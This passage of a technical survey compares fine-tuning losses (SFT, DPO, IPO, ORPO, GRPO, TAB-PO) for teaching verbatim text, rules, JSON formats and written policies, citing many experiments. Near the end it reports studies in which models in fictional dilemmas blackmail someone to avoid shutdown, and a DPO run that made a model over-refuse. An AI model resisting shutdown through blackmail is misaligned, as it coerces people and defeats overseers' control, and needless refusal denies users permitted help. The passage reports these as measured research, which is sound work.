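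The planted paths are a harder test, because nothing in a program indicates which of the 100 paths belongs in it. SFT reproduced half of them correctly. IPO's 0.6% is about what a model would score by picking one of the paths at random, so the model may never have learned the paths, or it may have learned them but not where they belong. In either case, IPO did not teach it to put the right path in each program. The missing details about the pairs limit this result too, since a poor choice of rejected answers could also explain it.

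SFT did not guarantee recall either. The model in the table memorized fewer than one in five lines of code after 18 passes over its data. It also completed 51% of single lines on a standard coding test, compared with 71% for the control model.

### Preference pairs that increase quotation

The strongest evidence that DPO can increase verbatim text comes from Zhang, Marone and colleagues' *Verifiable by Design* (2024). Their method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to quote Wikipedia so that readers can check its answers more easily. They scored each answer by the share of its 25-character fragments that appear in a copy of Wikipedia. For each of up to 20,000 questions, they sampled several answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, chose two of similar length with clearly different scores, and ran DPO with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

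The average score on new questions rose from 34.9 to 54.5. On questions from a Reddit forum that the training had not covered, it rose from 26.8 to 41.4. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also improved. But sampling 32 answers from the model before DPO and keeping the highest-scoring one already gave 50.4. The model could therefore already produce most of the quoted text, and DPO made it do so on the first attempt.

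In a second experiment, the base version of Llama 2 7B continued Wikipedia passages from their first 32 tokens. This time Zhang and colleagues included SFT on the true continuations of 20,000 other passages:

| Training | Share of fragments found in Wikipedia | Overlap with the true continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 21.8 |
| SFT on true continuations | 29.1 | 21.9 |
| None, best of 32 samples | 47.9 | 23.8 |
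| DPO on the model's own samples | 59.2 | 23.1 |

DPO more than doubled the share of fragments quoted from anywhere in Wikipedia, while SFT barely changed it. The last column matters more for exact reproduction because it compares the output with the one correct passage, the text that came next. DPO raised that score by only 1.3 points.

The score rewards any 25-character fragment from any article. That is only four or five English words, so a model can raise its score with stock phrases that occur in thousands of biographies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. They also chose not to use real Wikipedia passages as preferred answers, partly to keep the training data on-policy. The experiment therefore does not test whether DPO can teach a model a passage it would not have written by itself.

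### Preference pairs that suppress recall

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) used DPO to discourage verbatim reproduction. They searched a million web documents for passages that Llama 3.1 8B could continue almost verbatim and kept the 16,000 closest matches. Another model paraphrased each passage, and DPO trained Llama to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

They then tested recall on passages that were not in the training set. For book and web passages, the model received the opening and had to continue it. For quotations, it received only a title and author. A text counted as recalled if more than half of it overlapped with the original, a much looser standard than exact match:

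| Training | Book passages | Web passages | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| SFT on the paraphrases | 11.8% | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| DPO, random passages rejected | 12.6% | 24.4% | 15.5% |
| DPO, memorized passages rejected | 1.6% | 21.6% | 1.5% |

SFT on the paraphrases left most verbatim recall in place, whereas lowering the probability of the originals nearly eliminated recall of books and quotations. The effect was strongest when the model had memorized the rejected passages. In other web text, the passages that were most probable before training also tended to lose the most probability. DPO is evidently good at making exact text less likely, and the loss spreads to strings that appear in no preference pair. A developer who uses pairs that penalize copying should check whether the model can still produce the exact strings it needs.

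A variant of the method comes closer to testing whether DPO can teach exact text. Chen and colleagues labelled half the pairs "Copying: Yes" and swapped the answers in those pairs, so the memorized original became the preferred one. They trained Tulu 3 8B, a model built on Llama 3.1, on these pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. Quotation recall was 28.0% before training. After training, it was 27.5% with the "Yes" label and 10.5% with the "No" label. When they left out the ordinary data, recall was 21.0% with "Yes" and zero with "No".

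The model had learned when to withhold text it could reproduce, but training it to prefer verbatim text did not increase its recall. This is weak evidence that DPO could not have increased recall, because half of the pairs taught the opposite preference under a different label, and the model could already reproduce the preferred originals, so it had little to learn from them.

### Exact completion of unseen code

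A direct comparison of losses with exact match as the score appeared in 2026. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to fill gaps in code. In each of about 100,000 pairs, the preferred answer was the developer's real code and the rejected answer was a near-copy with an error such as an invented method name. SFT used only the preferred answers, while DPO and ORPO used both. Under greedy decoding, an output had to match the real code exactly, apart from spacing. These are the results on 1,950 gaps from a benchmark of such errors:

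| Training | 3B | 3B, extra lines removed | 7B | 7B, extra lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 52.0% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 59.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

DPO made both models much worse than before training. ORPO did slightly better than SFT on the same pairs, so the near-copies themselves did not cause the decline. ORPO may have avoided it because its loss includes an SFT term.

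Only a small part of DPO's failure here comes from models writing past the end of the gap, which is the explanation Erfanian and colleagues give. When they cut every output to the correct number of lines, the 7B model's score rose by 1.6 points, leaving it 36 points below SFT. The cut outputs were considerably closer to the real code than the full ones, but most still contained an error.

Poor settings may also have contributed to the collapse. The paper gives no value of $\beta$ for DPO, and its record of computing jobs lists only four completed DPO and ORPO runs, one for each loss and model size, so the settings were probably not tuned. The 3B model trained with DPO did score higher than the SFT version on all three parts of a separate Python test, though each part has fewer than 170 examples.

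All these gaps came from code outside the training set, so the experiment measured how well each loss taught the models to complete new code exactly, not how much training text they could reproduce.

### Eliciting a known string and installing a new one

Differences in the target's starting probability explain much of the conflict between these results. Eliciting a string means getting a model to write something it already gives a reasonable probability, while installing one means teaching it something it would almost never write. If a target has a probability of 0.1, 32 samples will include it 97% of the time, and a program can pick it out as the preferred answer. If its probability is one in a trillion, the samples will practically never include it, so someone has to supply the text.

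*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) treats acquiring new knowledge and answering correctly from it as separate problems, so its method for updating what a model knows first trains the model on the new text in the ordinary way, then applies DPO. The paper also warns that DPO learns any systematic difference between preferred and rejected answers, even one unrelated to their content.

Quote-Tuning and the switch that Chen and colleagues trained are both clear cases of eliciting. The planted paths are the clearest case of installing, and SFT reached 50% on them while IPO reached 0.6%. The code lines fall in between, because the surrounding program makes many of them fairly predictable. That may be why IPO did so well on them, but Pappu and colleagues do not report how probable the lines were before training.

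The best evidence that a pairwise loss can install new text comes from short answers. Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, changed individual facts in a model, such as the network that first aired a programme. Their method, KDPO, builds the rejected answer one position at a time. It gives the model the correct tokens up to that point and takes whichever token the model then ranks first. With $w_k$ for the correct token at position $k$ and $l_k$ for the model's own choice, a step follows

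$$\sum_k \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid x, w_{<k}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l_k \mid x, w_{<k})\big].$$

The two terms cancel where the model already ranks the correct token first. Everywhere else, the step raises the correct token's probability relative to that of its strongest competitor. Both terms use the same context, which avoids the problem ordinary DPO has with the shared text after an error. The method updates the rejected answer every eight steps, so if probability moves to a third token, that token is pushed down next. Training stops early if the model's choices match the whole target.

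After 100 consecutive edits, KDPO succeeded on average in 90.2% of tests with Llama 3 8B and 92.8% with Llama 2 7B. SFT on the new answers, restricted to one layer of the network, scored 87.7% and 93.1%. The tests included both original and reworded questions. KDPO did less damage to unrelated knowledge, which is an advantage of the pairwise form.

In Rozner and colleagues' tests, ordinary DPO did about as well as KDPO after 100 edits but clearly worse after 500. Some of its errors look like displacement to a third token. For example, when the target was "NBC", the DPO-trained model wrote "NationalBC". Even so, the results show that DPO can install at least some new text.

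The answers in that study are only a few tokens long, whereas a legal notice may need hundreds of correct tokens in a row. None of these studies compared how well the same model reproduces long, unfamiliar strings after training on them with SFT and with DPO. For such strings, the case against DPO rests on the analysis of its loss and gradients and, less directly, on the planted paths, which tested IPO with preference pairs built in an unknown way.

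## Tests on exact rules and structured formats

An exact rule usually allows many correct outputs. A model that must include one word from each of two lists, or return a record with the right labels, can vary everything else. The preferred answer can therefore become less likely without reducing compliance, if the lost probability goes to other correct outputs. Tests on rules measure whether it does, which tests of verbatim recall cannot do because they have only one correct output.

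### A rule with two parts

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) tested a rule meant to counter gender stereotypes in descriptions of workers. Each sentence had to contain at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "confident", and at least one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring". The prompt asked the model to complete an opening such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. It did not mention the rule, so the model could learn it only from training.

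Mahesh trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three random seeds per method. SFT used 750 compliant sentences, and DPO used 750 pairs in which a compliant sentence was preferred to an unbalanced one. The outputs divided as follows:

| Output contains | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of word | 99.87% | 4.51% |
| Agentic words only | 0.01% | 18.36% |
| Communal words only | 0.10% | 10.85% |
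| Neither | 0.03% | 66.29% |

The SFT sentences came from 18 templates with a slot for each kind of word. A model can comply every time by copying the templates and filling both slots, so the score does not show that the tested model learned "and" as a general rule. The tested model did fill the slots with all 100 possible word pairs.

Mahesh does not report how often Llama 3.1 8B complied before training, so the effect of DPO is uncertain. Three other models with no training on the task, including GPT-4o, used a word from either list in 13–20% of outputs and never combined words from both lists. DPO may therefore have raised compliance from almost nothing to 4.5%.

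When a rule can be written as code, developers can also enforce it during decoding. Mahesh applied Ctrl-G to GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Ctrl-G restricts the choice of tokens so that every finished sentence follows the rule. Compliance was therefore 100%, but the sentences used only 13 of the 100 word pairs.

### Whether a ranking can express "and"

A ranking can encode the rule that a sentence must contain both kinds of word. Mahesh concludes instead that pairwise preferences cannot express "and", because a comparison ranks two outputs without specifying what an output must contain. If a sentence gets a reward of 1 for containing both kinds of word and 0 otherwise, then with $\beta = 0.1$, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's odds of compliance by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the reference model complied 1% of the time, the optimal model would comply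 99.6% of the time. Comparisons that place compliant sentences above every kind of non-compliant sentence contain the information needed for this ordering.

Mahesh is right that a model can lower the DPO loss and still write mostly unbalanced sentences. But this follows from likelihood underdetermination and would be just as true of a rule with one part.

The preference pairs may explain much of the failure. In the published example, the preferred text is "ambitious and caring in their innovative designs" and the rejected text is "ambitious and driven to create bold structures", which has agentic words but no communal ones. If every rejected sentence had only one kind of word, no pair ranked a compliant sentence above one with neither kind. That would match the most common failure, since two-thirds of the outputs contained neither kind.

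Both texts also begin with "ambitious and", so the pair favours "caring" over "driven" as the next word but does not directly make "ambitious" more likely.

The training runs were also unequal. DPO started from the general chat model, without an SFT stage to make compliant sentences common, and used a quarter of SFT's learning rate. Both methods ran for three epochs, or about 140 steps. Starting DPO from the SFT model, or adding a likelihood term, would have better tested whether preference training can work for this rule.

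Mahesh extends the conclusion to RLHF, IPO and KTO without testing those methods. The conclusion is least plausible for reinforcement learning, where a reward function can check for both kinds of word.

### Rules that a program can check

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) directly tested preference pairs in which the preferred answer obeyed every rule in the prompt and the rejected answer broke at least one. Each prompt combined a task with up to five rules, such as a limit on the number of sentences or a word that must appear several times. Five other models wrote answers, and a program checked them. The resulting dataset had pairs for 31,751 prompts.

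They compared DPO on these pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same prompts. GRPO samples a group of answers from the model being trained, scores them with the checking program and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Both methods started from two versions of Tulu 3 8B. IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, uses 25 types of rule that also appeared in training. IFBench, a new test, has 300 prompts and 58 types of rule that did not. The scores are percentages:

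| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B with SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B with SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B with SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B with SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

DPO improved three of the four scores, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot learn combined rules from preferences. The scores after training use strict marking, but Pyatkin and colleagues do not say whether the starting scores do. If the starting scores were marked more leniently, DPO's gains would look smaller than they are.

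GRPO clearly did better than DPO on the types of rule used in training. On new types, it led by 3.4 points from one starting model and 1.3 from the other. The sampling error on 300 prompts is about 2.6 points, so the 1.3-point lead could easily be chance.

GRPO had several advantages besides its loss. It trained on the model's own answers, and its reward gave credit for each rule obeyed, whereas a preference pair records only that one answer obeyed them all and the other did not. The pairs also had few correct answers to prompts that combined many rules. The five models satisfied all the rules in only 6–26% of their answers, and of those fully correct answers, 54% came from prompts with one rule and 2% from prompts with five.

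The setting $\beta = 5$ may also have limited DPO. With ordinary summed log probabilities, the weight on a pair's gradient falls to about 1% of its starting value at a margin of 1, when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown only 2.7-fold. Averaging the log probabilities over tokens would make this effect much weaker, but Pyatkin and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

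A shortage of usable examples can limit SFT as well as DPO. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) sampled 64 answers to each instruction, then compared DPO, repeated rounds of DPO, and SFT on the model's own correct answers. None of the three meaningfully improved IFEval scores. SFT needs at least one correct answer per instruction, and DPO needs both a correct and an incorrect one, so many instructions produced no training data. Because SFT failed too, the pairwise loss was probably not the main obstacle in that experiment.

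Rewarding exact compliance can also make a model's responses worse in other ways. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asked for the best price for a flower shop's plants and required certain keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold without answering the question. For the version with the highest IFEval score, 92.2%, the score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

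To counter this, they added a bonus when an answer obeyed a rule and scored well with a general reward model, and a deduction when it obeyed the rule but scored badly. This brought the chat score back to 31.6, with 86.1% on IFEval. The preference signal restored general quality while the program kept checking the rules.

### Records that differ in a few tokens

Structured formats pose a narrower problem. JSON, a common data format, stores information in labelled fields, and most of its tokens are punctuation and field names. Two records can differ in only one label, such as "Metric" in place of "OtherScientificTerm", and that label may be the only thing that matters to the user.

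*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in two extraction tasks. In PV-Miner, a model must label messages between patients and clinicians with a broad code and a finer sub-code, and quote the passage that supports each label. In SciERC, it must identify scientific terms, the relations between them, and coreference (which mentions refer to the same thing).

They first ran SFT on correct records, then built preference pairs from the remaining mistakes. Each rejected output was a valid record with a plausible error, such as a confusable label, a missing or extra item, or a wrong link. About 60% of the pairs used errors the SFT model had made on separate validation data, and the rest used ambiguities that human experts had identified.

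#### Gradient dilution

As in the payment notice, DPO's gradients cancel only on the tokens before two answers first differ. Fodeh and colleagues divide the remaining gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}} \;\propto\; -\,(G_{\text{critical}} + G_{\text{other}}).$$

Critical tokens determine the labels, quoted passages and links in an output, while the remaining tokens supply punctuation, field names and other formatting. Each preference pair is meant to correct the critical tokens, but DPO uses part of each update on the formatting tokens, a problem called gradient dilution. Critical tokens make up only 20.0% of the output in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC.

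These shares exaggerate the problem if taken as shares of the gradient, because a model usually predicts punctuation well after SFT, and well-predicted tokens have small gradients. Fodeh and colleagues therefore also measured the gradients. They found that DPO and its variants still directed a visible part of each update to formatting, while their own method directed more of the update to critical tokens.

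#### Preferred-token erosion

Preferred-token erosion is a fall in the probability of an individual token in the preferred answer while the margin grows. It can occur even if the preferred answer as a whole becomes more probable. Write $\delta_t^w$ and $\delta_t^l$ for the changes in log probability of the tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. The margin changes by

$$\sum_t \delta_t^w - \sum_t \delta_t^l,$$

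so a loss on one preferred token does no damage to the loss function if the other terms outweigh it.

Suppose the correct label in a record has a probability of 0.5 and the record's other tokens have a combined probability of 0.08. If training lowers the label's probability to 0.1 and raises the combined probability of the other tokens to 0.6, the probability of the whole record rises from 4% to 6%, so a log of the preferred answer's total probability would show an improvement. But given the right text before the label, sampling now produces the correct label only 10% of the time, and greedy decoding will write a wrong one if any alternative has a probability above 0.1.

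#### The barrier on low-confidence tokens

TAB-PO adds a likelihood penalty to DPO that applies only to preferred tokens with a probability below a threshold $\tau$. If $S$ is the set of those tokens and $|S|$ is their number, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t}).$$

The program rebuilds $S$ at every step, and the penalty is zero when no token is below the threshold. The reference settings were $\tau = 0.87$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

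Dividing by $|S|$ concentrates the penalty on the tokens where the model is weak. If a 40-token record has one weak token, a likelihood term averaged over the whole record would give that token a weight of 1/40, while the barrier gives it full weight. Unlike DPO, the barrier also acts on shared tokens before the error. It can raise the probability of a token that was improbable from the start, whereas DPOP's penalty applies only when the whole answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

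The threshold is too low for long exact strings when outputs are sampled. If each token in a 40-token string reaches a probability of 0.87, the penalty disappears. Greedy decoding would then reproduce the string every time, but sampling would produce it only 0.4% of the time.

#### What the comparison found

Fodeh and colleagues trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct and the share of correct items that the model found. It gives partial credit, so it is looser than an exact match on the whole record. Averaged over the six models, these are the changes in F1 points from SFT alone:

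| Training after SFT | PV-Miner code | PV-Miner sub-code | SciERC relations | SciERC coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| DPOP | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| IPO | −42.3 | −44.4 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +6.2 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

Plain DPO did little harm here and sometimes helped. It improved coreference in all six models, and it raised Qwen2.5 14B by 3.4 points on codes and 3.8 on sub-codes. Its worst result was a loss of 5.1 points on codes with Qwen2.5 1.5B. These changes are small compared with the collapse in Mahesh's experiment. One likely reason is that, after the SFT stage, the model could already write valid records before DPO began.

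IPO collapsed on PV-Miner, where the 70-billion-parameter model's score on codes fell from 83.7 to 8.5, but it performed about as well as DPO on SciERC. The settings, rather than the loss itself, may therefore have caused the collapse. Razin and colleagues had also found IPO unstable at higher learning rates.

TAB-PO's advantage is large and consistent, but the comparison does not show how much of it comes from selecting low-confidence tokens. None of the six rival methods adds an ordinary likelihood term to DPO, and no run simply continues SFT. In tests with Llama 3.2 3B on PV-Miner, raising $\tau$ to 0.95, which applies the penalty to more tokens, changed the code and sub-code scores by less than 0.2 points. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 improved the sub-code score by another 2.7 points. An ordinary likelihood term might therefore have achieved much of the gain.

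A low threshold of $\tau = 0.25$ reduced the score on codes from 80.5 to 61.6, well below the 74.8 that plain DPO reached with the same model. Lack of support for weak tokens cannot fully explain the drop, because plain DPO gives them none. With very few tokens below the threshold, each one gets a large share of the penalty, which may have made training unstable.

Another test gave critical tokens more weight in the preference loss to address dilution directly. This raised the sub-code score from 78.1 to 79.6 and the SciERC relations score from 46.7 to 47.1. The baseline already included the barrier, which may have solved most of the problem.

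### Preference training on the format alone

The Ling Team at Ant Group used a stricter form of token selection in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), its report on the Ling models. After ordinary DPO, the models' answers were still unclear in places and did not always follow formatting instructions. The team added another round of DPO on pairs with the same reasoning but different formatting, and computed the loss only on the formatting.

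If $F_w$ and $F_l$ are the positions of the formatting tokens in the two answers, the masked loss replaces each answer's log probability with a sum over those positions only:

$$\sum_{t\in F_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t\in F_l} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t}).$$

Without the mask, DPO could penalize sound reasoning in the rejected answer just because it came after a formatting difference. The mask removes that direct penalty, but training can still change the reasoning tokens' probabilities through the shared weights. The masked loss also stays the same if the log-probabilities of the unmasked tokens in both answers fall by the same amount, so the correct formatting can still lose probability.

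Scores rose on all seven benchmarks that the team reports, which have specific formatting requirements. They include:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | DPO, then format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.8% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| MATH | 79.0% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| GaoKao | 51.7% | 57.1% | 63.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.3% | 43.4% | 44.9% |

The results support preference training as a way to correct formats, at least in a model that already writes good answers. The evidence for some of the gains is weaker than it looks. The three GaoKao scores are consistent with a test of 91 questions, and if so, the last rise of 6.6 points is six more correct answers. The team also reports no run without the mask and no SFT on the same correctly formatted answers, so either the mask or the extra training on formatting could have produced the improvement.

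### Written rules of behaviour

Developers also train models to follow written policies, such as rules about which requests to refuse. A model may be able to recite a policy, obey it in cases like those in training, or apply it to situations training didn't cover, but being able to do one of these doesn't guarantee that it can do the others.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a model both the text of the rules and how to apply them. OpenAI put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, had a model reason about it and answer, and then removed the policy from the prompt. SFT on the reasoning and the answer taught the model to recall the policy. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the policy. OpenAI kept the SFT recipe for GPT-5 and used the written policies in both stages.

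OpenAI argues that earlier methods, including RLHF, use written rules only to label training data, so the model never learns the rules. This is a good argument against training on labels alone, but it applies less clearly to DPO, because a developer could use answers that quote and explain the rules as preferred answers. DPO would then train on the text of the rules, with the usual risk of making the model less likely to produce that text.

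The resulting model, o1, did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tests of both harmful compliance and needless refusal, but these models differ in far more than their safety training. The report does not compare o1 with a model trained on the same material with a pairwise loss, so it does not show whether DPO would have done worse.

Anthropic's experiments separate the three abilities more clearly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models from 2025 on material about the company's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. They tested factual recall of the document, answers to open-ended questions about values, and conduct in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

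Models recalled the constitution's rules better after training on ordinary documents about it than after training on the same content written as questions and answers. Models with better recall also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and to blackmail less. But reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended scores.

Kutasov and colleagues ran SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to do harm in dilemmas much like those in the test. The rate of harmful conduct fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included reasoning about ethics. SFT on correct behaviour was therefore not enough by itself, because copying the action in a demonstration is easier than learning which feature of the case calls for it.

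The training datasets ranked differently on new cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never chose blackmail in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A dataset in which the assistant only advised people on their own ethical problems matched the improvement from the imitation dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better in a broader audit. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

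OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found less transfer from a related method, training on documents about well-behaved AI. This changed the model's behaviour in situations similar to the training material, but the effect weakened as situations became less similar. In tests where the model acted as an agent, its results were indistinguishable from those of a model trained without the extra documents.

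Kutasov and colleagues also report no DPO run or other pairwise baseline. In their closest comparison, choosing SFT transcripts with a preference model worked worse than choosing them with a language model that checked for harmful conduct. They think the preference model judged these cases poorly. Both runs used the same training loss, so the result concerns the quality of the scores.

Other developers have used DPO to teach written principles. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a larger model wrote the preferred answers with a constitution in its prompt, while the model to be trained wrote the rejected ones without the constitution. The loss also included a likelihood term with a weight of 0.1 and a penalty on each token's divergence from the reference model, so any success of this recipe doesn't show that the pairwise loss is enough by itself.

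The source of the preferred answer can matter as much as the rule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two attempts to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. Developers first used refusals written by people as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and DPO on these pairs made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers avoided both problems by prompting the model to write its own refusals and using those as the preferred answers. Developers cannot do this when their policy prescribes the exact wording of a refusal.
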